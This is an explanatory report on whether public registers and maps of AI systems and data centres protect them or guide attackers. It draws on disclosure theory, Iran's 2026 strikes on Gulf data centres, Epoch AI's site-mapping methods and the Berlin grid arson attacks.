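# Do public lists of sensitive AI systems and sites protect them or guide attackers?

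## How a list can help defenders and attackers

Governments, companies and researchers list artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the harmful things that AI models can do, and the buildings where AI runs. People must know that something exists before they can inspect, protect or debate it, and states have long listed dams, chemical plants, hospitals and rare animals for the same reason. But when a list is public, an entry that helps an inspector may also help a saboteur. Security scholars have debated this trade-off for decades, mostly in relation to terrorism and computer break-ins.

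The AI lists come in three kinds. A list of systems names particular products or uses. The main example is the European Union's register of high-risk AI systems, which EU law places under strict duties because of their uses, such as hiring, policing or running a power grid. A register is an official list with rules on who must be on it, what each entry must contain and who may read it. A list of capabilities names what models can do, especially dangerous capabilities that would seriously help someone trying to cause large-scale harm. A list of infrastructure sites names places, above all large data centres. Like power, water and telecommunications, these are critical infrastructure, meaning facilities and networks whose failure would seriously harm a society.

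Who counts as an attacker depends on what the list covers. For a data centre, it may be a saboteur or an army, as in Iran's 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf. For a hiring system, it may be a data thief or an applicant who wants to fool the filter. For a dangerous capability, it is someone who wants to use the model to cause harm rather than attack the model itself.

### What an entry reveals and what the defending side gains

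An entry can reveal that a system or site is valuable, where it is, or how it is weak, and it often reveals one of these without the others. A street address reveals only location. A government's list of critical sites reveals their value even without addresses, because it shows which sites the government believes it must not lose. An auditor's finding that a safeguard fails on a certain kind of request reveals a weakness. Publishers can separate the three through tiered access, publishing part of a record to everyone and the rest only to approved readers.

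The most obvious benefit to defenders is better protection. An owner who learns that a site is on a list may guard it better, and neighbours, insurers and regulators who learn the same may insist on it. Their pressure matters because private owners tend to spend too little on protection. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) gives the example of a chemical plant whose owner would pay for repairs after an attack but probably not for the neighbours' medical care, the clean-up or the area's lost trade, and so has no business reason to guard against those losses. The paper also describes American power companies that kept no spares for many of the large custom-built transformers in their substations, although a replacement can take months. According to the paper, the companies got serious about spares only after many articles had described the weakness. This evidence is only suggestive,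 because the blackout of August 2003, which hit fifty million people, happened in the same years and may have influenced the companies as much.

Lists also support oversight, because citizens, journalists and courts must know that a police force is using a system before they can ask whether it should. A list may deter attackers if it shows them that a site is watched or fortified. It can also help prove what a commander knew, since one who had a hospital's coordinates cannot later plead ignorance of what stood there. That proof is useful even when the list fails to prevent the attack, so it is easy to overlook when counting losses.

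### Expected loss with and without a list

Simple arithmetic shows why the balance differs so much from one list to another. The expected loss per unit of damage is the chance that the attacker finds the target, times the chance that an attacker who has found it attacks, times the chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying this by the money or lives that would be lost if the target were destroyed gives the total expected loss. The figures in this table are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

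| | Chance of finding | Chance of attack once found | Chance of success | Expected loss per unit of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre, unlisted | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0045 |
| Data centre, listed | 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Hidden animal colony, unlisted | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0225 |
| Hidden animal colony, listed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The data centre is visible from space, so an attacker would very likely have found it anyway, and listing it raises that chance only from 0.9 to 1. If listing also brings better guards, and an attack's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected loss drops by about a ninth. Listing the colony raises its expected loss twentyfold, because secrecy was almost its only protection, collectors or poachers who know where it is are quite likely to come, and the publisher of the list sends no guards.

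Listing the data centre makes it safer only if attackers' chance of success falls below 0.45, which a better fence might achieve. For the colony, that chance has to fall below 0.045, so the wardens would need to stop more than 95 attempts in 100. The better hidden a site is, the more protection a list must bring to make up for exposing it.

However, the data centre's gain depends on the assumption that listing leaves the chance of attack at 0.01. If being listed makes the site look like a valuable target and raises that chance to just over 0.011, the gain disappears.

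Shapiro and Siegel's formal model has much the same structure. In it, a government decides whether to release information about a vulnerable site. Release makes terrorists more likely to know of the site, but it usually lowers the chance that an attack there succeeds, since outsiders can help fix the problem or press the owner to do so. They think most public debate considers only the harm. They argue that release tends to be worthwhile when it brings officials little political backlash, greatly reduces the chance of a successful attack, and does little to help terrorists discover the site, perhaps because they already know of it.

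Unlike the other conditions, the backlash condition concerns officials rather than the site. An official who names a site takes the blame if somebody then attacks it, but the harm done by silence is rarely blamed on anyone. Shapiro and Siegel note that this can lead officials to withhold information even when releasing it would benefit society overall. This is a reason to discount official caution somewhat, but not to ignore it.

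They also think a large society full of engineers and academics will nearly always make better use of released facts than a terrorist group will. This is plausible if the attacker is a small underground cell, but less so if it is a state with satellites and an intelligence service, although such a state probably learns least from a public list.

A list can lower the odds that an attack succeeds, and it can also reduce the damage if one does, which the arithmetic doesn't count. For example, firefighters can limit the harm if they know which chemicals a plant stores.

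### Attention hazard

Publishing sensitive facts can help attackers even if the facts were already public, though a common defence of publishing is that they were. Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an attention hazard as the risk that comes from merely drawing attention to a potent idea or fact, even one that is already "known". There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for the ones that work best. Anyone who picks out the most potent few has done a good part of that search for the attacker. In Bostrom's example, biological defence experts who talk constantly about viral attacks signal to an adversary that viruses are a more promising place to look than conventional explosives.

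Lists direct attention more than most writing does, because their purpose is to select. This matters especially for lists of dangerous capabilities. When a safety team ranks the ten most worrying things a model can do, the ranking helps defenders set priorities, but the better it is, the more it helps attackers too. The attention can make attackers more likely to find a capability they had never thought to look for, and more likely to use one in an attack if they knew about it but not that experts feared it.

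Secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal something may conclude that it is valuable and study it harder. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Removing a list that has been online for years may likewise point adversaries to the entries that worry the publisher. Bostrom is listing possible harms here and does not estimate how often they happen or how they compare with the benefits of openness. This attention hazard is therefore something to look for in each case, and is not evidence against lists in general.

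### When does disclosure help security?

Many computer-security experts hold that secrecy does not make a system secure ("no security through obscurity"), while the military tradition holds that disclosure helps the enemy ("loose lips sink ships"). In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) tries to explain when each view is right. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem.

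The two questions together give four situations, which Swire names. In the Open Source paradigm, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, as when anybody may read and improve a program's code. In the Military paradigm it does the reverse, as when an army reveals the location of a minefield. Under Information Sharing it helps both sides a lot, which makes this the hard case and the one where restricted circulation looks most attractive. In the Public Domain it helps both sides little, because everybody already knows the information. The data centre in the table is close to the Public Domain, with some help to defenders, and the colony clearly fits the Military paradigm.

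How much secrecy helps defenders depends a lot on whether attackers can try more than once. A 2001 draft by Swire, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may well fall in, but if he survives or a friend sees him fall, later trespassers will know to step around it. Hidden defences therefore work best against a first attack. They work badly where attackers can probe easily and often and share what they learn, as they can with firewalls, mass-market software and encryption. Defenders can regain some of the advantage by filling in old pits and digging new ones, so that attackers can't rely on what they learned before.

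List entries can be roughly sorted by whether defenders can change what they reveal. Defenders can patch a software weakness, which makes the published information out of date. They can't move a data centre or a cliff where birds nest, so publishing its location can't be undone.

Swire adds that disclosure helps defenders more when there are many of them, when there is no way to inform them without also informing attackers, and when no chain of command can order them to put defences in place. By that test, infrastructure lists look less necessary than software warnings, because a country has few enough large data centres that a ministry could contact every owner. Shapiro and Siegel agree that a government can usually take information about a known weakness directly to the people responsible for the site, but they object that telling owners does not make them act. When the US Nuclear Regulatory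 Commission revised the attack that power plants must be able to repel, it left out certain weapons that intelligence assessments had treated as a threat, because the industry thought defending against them too expensive. In such a case, publication helps mainly by putting pressure on the owner.

The weakness of Swire's model is that its factors are hard to measure. In an online exchange with the security specialist Adam Shostack, Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate how much attackers learn from an attack.

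### Announcing defences, hiding them, and displacement

Game theorists have studied the narrower question of whether a defender should let attackers see how it has spread its guards, fences and money. Two well-known answers seem to conflict.

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, study a defender who protects several sites and an attacker who picks one. The attacker sees the defences perfectly, but the defender does not know how much the attacker values each site. The attacker multiplies each site's value by the chance that an attack on it would succeed, and attacks the site with the highest product. In this setting the defender does better by making its defences public. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, explains that openness cannot leave the defender worse off, because it can always choose the same allocation in public that it would have chosen in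 secret. Openness may also help, because visibly defending the most valuable sites steers the attacker towards less damaging ones.

That steering is called displacement, meaning an attacker's move from a protected or hidden target to another one. It can also leave the defender worse off. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a defender would lose 10 if an attack on a small site succeeded and 100 if an attack on a large one did. The attacker values the sites at 50 and 60, perhaps because the small site is famous. Attacks succeed with chance 0.6 at the small site and 0.4 at the large one. The attacker's expected gain is 50 × 0.6 = 30 at the small site and 60 × 0.4 = 24 at the large one, so the attacker strikes the small site, and the defender's expected loss is 6. If the defender then hardens the small site until attacks there succeed with chance 0.3, the attacker's expected gain there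 falls to 15. The attacker switches to the large site, and the defender's expected loss rises to 40. Bier calls such a small site "too secure", and the defender could gain by guarding it less, even if that saved no money.

Whether hardening displaces an attack or ends it depends on what the attack costs the attacker in money, risk or retaliation. Suppose any attack in the example costs 25. Before the hardening, the attacker strikes the small site because the gain of 30 exceeds that cost. After the hardening, neither site is worth attacking, so the attack ends instead of moving to the other site.

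A calculation for a single site leaves out attacks displaced to other sites. The listed data centre's expected loss fell, but some of that risk may have moved to a neighbour. Bier gives an extreme example in which a costly technology makes every building above 100 storeys invulnerable, and attackers turn to buildings of 99. The owners of the tallest towers gain a great deal, but society gains almost nothing. Owners who are each responsible only for their own site will even overspend as they compete to be less attractive targets than their neighbours. So if a public list puts pressure on owners one at a time, part of the protection it brings may just move attacks to other sites.

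Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) gives more support to secrecy. In his model, the defender knows which sites are weak and the attacker does not. Adding guards to a weak site reduces the loss if an attack comes, but it may also reveal the weakness and attract an attack. When extra spending improves safety no more at weak sites than at strong ones, the risk of revealing weakness generally outweighs the benefit of extra protection. The defender then "pools", allocating resources the same way however weak any site is, so that the attacker cannot infer weakness from the guards. Visibly protecting weak sites may be worthwhile only where each extra unit of spending improves their safety more than it would at strong sites.

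The conflict comes from different assumptions. Bier and her colleagues assume that the attacker already knows how much the defender values each site and can see how well defended it is, so disclosure gives nothing away. Powell assumes that the defender has private information. In *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) find that truthful disclosure is best when the defender has no private information. When it has some, secrecy or even deception can be better, because a vulnerable defender can then pass for one that interests attackers less. Their numerical examples prove that such cases exist but don't show how common they are. They also found that if the attacker can see the last period's defences, secrecy or deception works for only one period, much as with Swire's pit.

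The argument for openness in Bier's work applies only to announcing that a site is well defended, not to announcing that it is weak or important. A register that records the same plain facts about every site is a form of pooling in Powell's sense. But one that grades sites by vulnerability, or names only the sites a government most fears losing, reveals what his defender tries to hide.

Bier acknowledges that secrecy can help defenders. It helps when protection comes in indivisible units and there are too few to cover every target, as with armed air marshals, who can ride on only some flights. It also helps when attackers don't know which target is valuable, since they may work it out from what the defender guards. And some attackers, including hackers, prefer well-defended targets for the glory of beating them, so advertising strong defenses can attract these attackers.

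### Did the list guide the attack?

An attack on a publicly listed site is usually not enough to show that the list guided the attacker, because officials list sites for their importance and attackers choose them for the same reason. For example, suppose a country has 1,000 data centres and publishes a list of the 100 largest. An attacker who has never seen the list but targets the largest data centres will strike only listed sites.

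Five kinds of evidence do better. None settles the matter alone, and they fail in different ways.

Comparing attacks on the same sites before and after listing shows whether anything changed, but not whether the list caused the change. Governments often list sites because a threat is growing, and in that case attacks would have risen without a list.

One way to test whether a list protects sites is to compare attacks on listed sites with attacks on similar unlisted sites over the same period. Similar unlisted sites are hard to find when the list includes all the important ones. Attacks that move from listed to unlisted sites also distort the comparison, making the list look more protective than it was. Software offers cleaner comparisons. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on software flaws that researchers had disclosed in full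 with attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets.

Attackers' own statements, in captured documents, confessions or published threats, can show that somebody consulted a list. But attackers boast and mislead, and most say nothing about their sources. Access logs are harder to fake. They show who opened a record and when, but only for registers that make readers identify themselves, and they don't record people who read a copy someone else passed on.

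Statements and logs can establish that an attacker used a list, but not that it made a difference, since someone may download a register and then strike a building whose owner advertises its address. A list's effect depends on what an attacker learns from it that they could not easily have learned elsewhere. RAND, an American research institute, included a similar idea in its three questions about public map data after 2001. Shapiro and Siegel suggest a quick proxy, asking whether a passer-by could notice the thing or, failing that, whether a directed internet search would turn it up. Trains carrying dangerous chemicals a few blocks from the US Capitol are easy to notice, so terrorists would learn little from a report about them. If the swabs that airports use to detect explosives routinely missed one class of explosive, finding that out would take research, and publishing it would help terrorists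 a great deal.

Bostrom's point about search means that "little cost" in the proxy has to cover all the work of finding the information. Looking up each address on a list of two hundred critical sites may take a minute, but working out which two hundred sites to look up could take an attacker months.

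## Iran's strikes and target lists for Gulf data centres, 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. A day later Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf, the first known military attack on public cloud services (computing that customers rent from a provider such as Amazon). Iran then published lists of further targets. This reverses the usual order, because the attacker wrote the lists and began striking before it published any of them. The case still gives a fair idea of what a hostile state needs to know about a data centre and how much of that was already public.

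### The first strikes

Before sunrise on Sunday 1 March, Shahed drones, which explode on impact, struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. The attacks disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery.

Accounts of the Bahrain damage differ. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, and Desmarais's Euronews article *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* both blame debris from a nearby strike. Amazon's statement of 2 March, reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026), describes a drone strike "in close proximity" to the building. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports that Iran claimed to have targeted the site. Amazon's version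 is the most likely because the company was best placed to inspect the damage, and debris from a drone exploding next door would fit that version too. A near miss would also fit Iran's claim, so it remains unclear whether Iran aimed at the building.

Sources differ on the number of damaged sites. ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, lists three in the UAE and one in Bahrain, but adds that drones directly struck only two of the UAE sites. Amazon counted two in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and most later reports use its count. ThaiCERT's third UAE site may be a miscount, or a location that lost service without being hit.

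RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. In its commentary, RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest by striking American technology companies, to disrupt military computing, and to make ordinary people feel the war when their bank cards stopped working. The first and last aims require only a large building that is well known as American.

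### Iran's published targets

Later in March, Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guard, published a list of about 30 locations it called "enemy technology infrastructure". Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, counted 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Many were offices, including the Tel Aviv office of the data-analysis company Palantir and an engineering centre of the chip designer Nvidia. Desmarais reports that Tasnim said it chose most of the sites because they developed AI or coordinated cloud services across the region, and four offices because they allegedly provided infrastructure for "military entities". The list also included the Amazon data centres in the UAE that Iran had already hit.

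On 31 March the Guard itself named 18 companies as legitimate targets. TNW's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026) lists 19, including Amazon and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42. The Guard threatened to destroy one facility for every assassination in Iran and told people within a kilometre of the companies' premises to leave. The deadline was 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April. The Guard named no buildings, so its statement revealed no locations.

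The video about Stargate UAE, a data-centre complex that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others, came next. Social-media posts carried the clip from 3 April, the date Small Wars Journal also gives, though some reports appeared only on 6 April. Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for Iran's central military headquarters, threatened energy and technology sites across the region if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens 'complete and utter annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* describes the video zooming in on what looks like empty desert on Google Maps, showing the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", and then cutting to a picture of the complex in the same place.

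Google may have hidden nothing. The Circuit reported that G42's construction subsidiary told a conference in October 2025 that a 40-foot sand dune had covered the whole site three months earlier. A map image taken before builders cleared the land would show bare desert without any censorship. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* also notes that readers can usually tell when a site has been censored, and documents Google blurring military sites and prisons in France and Belgium. But the taunt worked whether or not it was true, because it presented a building site as a secret that Iran had uncovered.

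### What happened to the listed sites

On 1 April Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility after an Iranian attack. The Financial Times reported that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations. Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026), which cites that report, says the strike hit the headquarters of Batelco, the telecommunications company that manages AWS systems in Bahrain. On 2 April Iran said it had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai. w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that Dubai's government called this fake news, then acknowledged a day later that debris from an intercepted weapon had fallen on the front of an Oracle building. Bahrain reported another fire on 5 April, again without naming a company. A ceasefire was in place by 9 April.

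On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore its Bahrain operations or one of its three availability zones (separate groups of data centres) in the UAE after the Iranian strikes. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company was still working on the other affected UAE zones and planned to replace the lost equipment. Most customers had recovered by copying data elsewhere or restoring backups, but data stored only in the lost locations was gone.

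Stargate UAE was still under construction in November, with its first phase due to open by the end of 2026. The Emirati authorities had begun to rethink the rest and are likely to replace a single campus of 26 square kilometres with data centres spread across the country, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They are also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground buildings, some inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

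These events provide little evidence about whether being on a list raised a site's risk. Iran hit Amazon's operations in Bahrain a day after the Guard named the company, but the Guard chose which companies to name, so the same decision probably led to both the threat and the strike. Most listed sites survived, but this doesn't show that the threats were empty, because the ceasefire followed within days and the threat to Stargate depended on an American attack on power plants.

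### Where Iran could have found the locations

Iran has not revealed how it found the buildings, and it may have used spies or other means that leave no public trace. But much of the information was easy to get. Cloud companies advertise their regions, the clusters of data centres that serve a given area. The Express Tribune's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026) listed Oracle's regions in Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Jeddah and Riyadh, Google's in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and Microsoft's in Qatar, from public announcements. Amazon opened its Bahrain region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. Such announcements usually name only the city or country, so an attacker would still have to find the building.

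Commercial directories, which help customers find space for their servers, close much of that gap because many print street addresses. Data Center Map now shows addresses and coordinates in some Middle Eastern countries only to paying subscribers, citing the region's "geopolitical situation" in *Stargate UAE*. Such restrictions do not affect copies that others have already made. Quirk (2026), in *Everything Routes Through a Data Center*, describes collecting records of 18,110 data centres in 116 countries from the public pages of five such sources, and offers the whole set as a free download. Quirk warns that many of the dots mark only a city, or even the middle of a country, so the collection is a poor guide to individual buildings, though it can still show a reader which cities to search.

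Stargate UAE is the most interesting case because its location had stayed at least partly secret. Reuters wrote that the location, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not publicly known when Iran published its map, and two people familiar with the project confirmed that the map was right. But G42 had announced the project during President Trump's 2025 visit to the UAE, named the city, and released time-lapse footage of cranes, foundations and some of the 3,500 workers. A campus of that size stands out in any recent satellite image, and Iran was already attacking the air base next to it. Withholding the address cannot have delayed Iran for long, if at all.

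RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used the data centres it hit, because cloud providers don't publish lists of clients or say where they host each client's work. The Guard told state media that the strikes were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting enemy military activity. A public record of which data centres did military work would therefore have helped Iran far more than a list of their addresses.

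But secrecy about data centres' clients can also harm civilians. An army that can't tell military from civilian data centres may treat all of them as suspect, as the Guard appears to have done. A published list of military sites might spare the others, but only if the attacker believed it and cared about the difference, and the owners of the listed sites would be unlikely to agree to it. Iran also had reasons to strike American companies regardless of what their computers were used for.

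### How Epoch AI maps data centres

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, keeps the most detailed public record of large AI data centres. The record began in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By 3 December 2026 it covered 96 sites, mostly in the United States, and Epoch estimated that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's working AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 per cent).

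According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, staff start with company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then look for the buildings in satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Much of the remaining information comes from permits. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often includes the address, the owner, the number of buildings planned and even blueprints.

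Epoch's search in Mississippi shows that a vague location hides little. The researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, scanned images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised some large buildings by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana. The same approach could narrow a cloud company's stated location from "Bahrain" to a street, although Epoch notes that standard AWS buildings have no obvious external cooling and are harder to analyse from above. Iran hit buildings of this kind, and a directory may have been more useful than satellite images for finding them.

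The staff then estimate how much computing a site can do. They count the cooling units, use the type and size of the fans to estimate how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers and their network. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Dividing IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need gives a rough number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers came to 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. But Epoch's staff first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Such errors matter to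 anyone studying the AI industry, but they would hardly matter to an attacker, who needs to know only that the site is very large.

Epoch publishes a street address for 82 of the 96 sites, the owner of the chips for 86, the likely users for 71 and the companies supplying energy for 19. Dated satellite images show construction progress and label features such as substations, backup power and cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives the site's address only as "Abu Dhabi" but includes a satellite image from November 2025. The entry may have gone online after Iran's video, so it isn't evidence that the video's makers used it.

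According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the hub is meant to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, similarly says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders have plenty of private data about AI and most other people have none. Neither the announcement nor the methodology includes a security policy, such as rules for withholding details or handling owners' requests to remove them. This omission matters because the hub now covers a country at risk of attack, even if little of its information is secret.

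The collection's ranking of the largest sites, with their owners and users, is the main information an attacker could not easily find elsewhere. A state could compile such a ranking itself, but a handful of saboteurs probably could not. Some attackers also choose targets for their symbolism, like those in Berlin who cited AI's energy use. A map with this information may be more useful to them than it was to Iran.

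### Secrecy around data centres in the United States and Europe

While researchers map data centres, many developers and local governments try to keep them secret. American developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before revealing which company is behind a project, and they often file early plans under a code name. The officials then know who wants the land and how much water and power the project will need, but residents do not.

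Public-records laws can also make it harder to keep information about data centres secret. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from obtaining figures for Google's local water use, arguing that they were a trade secret. The city released the figures in 2022. Google's campus now uses about a third of the city's water, according to *Use this map to find the data centers in your backyard* (2026). When the city later sought 150 acres of national forest, saying that its growing population needed the water, critics suspected that the water was really for Google. The dispute led Reksopuro, a University of Washington student, to build a public map of data centres and the laws on them, partly from Epoch's data.

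European rules have a similar effect. The European Union requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy and water use to a central database, but it publishes only totals because a 2024 regulation treats the figures for individual sites as commercially sensitive and keeps them confidential.

In these cases the stated reason for secrecy is mostly commercial. Developers want to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors, and an early announcement gives opponents more time to organise. Agreements that hide a company's name until construction starts do not protect the finished building from attack, since by then local people know where it is.

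The security argument is also serious. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls data centres "soft targets" because they cannot run without power, cooling and connections. He says an attack on the chillers or power supply can shut down an entire site. The Gulf strikes showed that the threat is real, and permits describing this equipment in detail are often easy to find online.

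Residents reply that the same permits show what will happen to their air, water and electricity bills. A data centre in Newton County, Georgia, uses 500,000 gallons of water a day, about a tenth of the county's supply, according to figures Quirk collects. Lawmakers in more than 30 American states introduced over 300 bills on data centres in 2026, and people can't usefully argue about those bills without knowing where the sites are or how much they consume. Residents who live next to a possible target also bear part of the security risk, so they have a strong interest in knowing that it is there.

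Secrecy can leave defenders uninformed as well as attackers. RUSI says most governments don't know in detail which essential services depend on which cloud buildings, or where those buildings are. A bank may likewise not know that its only backup is in the next building. The people who need this information are few and identifiable, so a confidential register for governments and major customers would help without a public map.

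### Which details are worth withholding?

Hiding the location of a very large data centre does very little to protect it from a state. The Emirati authorities seem to agree, since the measures they are considering are mostly meant to help data centres survive an attack. Spreading computing across smaller sites could make secrecy somewhat more useful again, because Epoch finds sites under 100 megawatts much harder to track. It would also limit what a single strike could destroy.

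Restricting satellite images hides changes to a site better than it hides the site's location. FAS reports that the imagery company Planet withheld its pictures of the Middle East in spring 2026 at the Trump administration's request. Old pictures still show where a data centre stands, but without new ones an attacker has more trouble seeing how much damage a strike did, whether the owner has repaired it, or where new defences have gone up.

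Details of how a site works are a better candidate for secrecy. A satellite image shows that a data centre has a substation and generators, but not whether a second power line could take over, how long the generators' fuel would last, how much of the cooling is spare, or which rooms hold the equipment that everything else depends on. These details could help an attacker with limited means do much more damage. They matter less to an attacker using explosive drones, since a hit almost anywhere on the building can start a fire. AWS reported that water used to fight the fires in March added to the damage.

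Residents rarely need these facts. They need the address, the owner, the total water and electricity use, the noise, and the number and emissions of the generators. A county could publish all of that and remove the blueprints and wiring diagrams from the permit file. Texas law already makes the technical details of particular vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure confidential. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a similar division, in which a report on weaknesses in American AI data centres circulated in full inside the White House and the public received a redacted version.

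The hard cases are details that are useful to both the public and attackers. Neighbours can use the total capacity of a site's backup generators to judge how much diesel exhaust to expect, and Epoch can use it to check its power estimates, but attackers could also use it to guess how long the site could run without the grid. The public use seems stronger here, because attackers can't tell from capacity alone how much fuel is on site or whether the generators would start. The case for publishing labelled satellite images is more doubtful. Outsiders need the labels to see which units Epoch counted and so check its estimates. For sites within range of a hostile army, Epoch could publish the count and the totals, and share the labelled images only with researchers who ask.

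## The Berlin grid attacks and Germany's bill to restrict infrastructure data

Arsonists blacked out parts of Berlin in September 2025 and January 2026. Politicians and network operators said public data made such attacks too easy, and an interior ministry bill to restrict access to infrastructure information became public in November 2026. The arsonists seem to belong to small underground groups, which would gain more from a published plan of the grid than a state with satellites would. If open data guides sabotage anywhere, the effect should therefore be visible in a case like this.

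### What burned

On 9 September 2025, a fire at two high-voltage pylons near the Adlershof technology park in south-east Berlin cut off power to about 50,000 customers, some for up to 35 hours. *Tatverdächtige identifiziert* (Mandurino, 2026) cites an estimate of up to 70 million euros in damage.

On 3 January 2026, in freezing weather, arsonists burned the cables on a bridge in Lichterfelde, in south-west Berlin. At first 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses lost power, according to stol.it's *Nach Brandanschlag weiter Tausende ohne Strom in Berlin*. The operator did not restore the whole supply until the fifth day, making this Berlin's longest power cut since the Second World War. Mandurino writes of about 100,000 people, while a parliamentary briefing gives just under 20,000 households, probably those still without power after several days.

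*Stromnetzsabotage in Berlin* (Steinmüller, 2026) reports that another fire apparently caused a power cut in the eastern district of Marzahn on 5 October 2026, and that a previously unknown group, "Kinder des Zorns" ("children of wrath"), claimed responsibility in an anti-capitalist letter.

### Who set the fires?

On the day of the September attack, anonymous authors posted a letter about it on the website Indymedia. After the January fire, a letter claimed responsibility in the name of a Vulkangruppe ("volcano group"), a label that left-wing extremists have used since 2011 for arson attacks on infrastructure in and around Berlin. The letter cited AI and its energy use. Earlier attacks under the label hit railway cables and, in 2021 and 2024, the power supply of Tesla's car factory outside the city.

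Berlin police consider the January letter authentic. Federal prosecutors suspect members of a group called "Vulkangruppe: Den Herrschenden den Saft abdrehen" (roughly, "cut off the rulers' juice"), according to the Bundesregierung's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from Green members of parliament. But anyone can sign a letter with a well-known name, and four days after the fire another Vulkangruppe posted a letter condemning the attack. Roderich Kiesewetter, a member of parliament, thought someone might have translated the claim of responsibility from Russian, but the claimants denied this in a second letter. In February the government said its security agencies were checking every lead, including possible Russian authorship.

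Mandurino reports, citing the newspaper Welt am Sonntag, that by July the federal police had identified suspects in the January case, without giving details. In the September case, Berlin prosecutors are investigating four people aged 28 to 36. Police searched 17 flats and other premises in four cities in March, and a year after the attack the investigation was still open, according to dpa-AFX's *Anschlag auf Strom in Adlershof* (2026).

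### Did public data guide the arsonists?

Franziska Giffey, Berlin's senator for the economy and energy, said the attackers had probably used public information, and within days of the January fire she called for the protection of sensitive infrastructure data. BDEW, the association of energy and water companies, complained that operators were presenting their networks to everyone practically "on a silver platter". By the end of January the governing coalition had also stated that publicly available data was a considerable security risk because it made attacks and spying easier.

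Investigators have not published any evidence that the arsonists used such data. They may have some, since the government told parliament in February that the investigation covered preparations for the attack and refused to reveal more while it continued. Police seized phones in March that could show what the September suspects had downloaded, but in July those suspects were in court trying to stop police from analysing the phones.

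Another case shows that a target list by itself proves little about how its writer found the targets. The Insider reports that in September 2026 police near Aachen arrested a 48-year-old man suspected of a series of attacks on the German power supply and found handwritten notes on more than 160 targets in his camper van. He could have copied the targets from official websites or noted them on his drives through the countryside.

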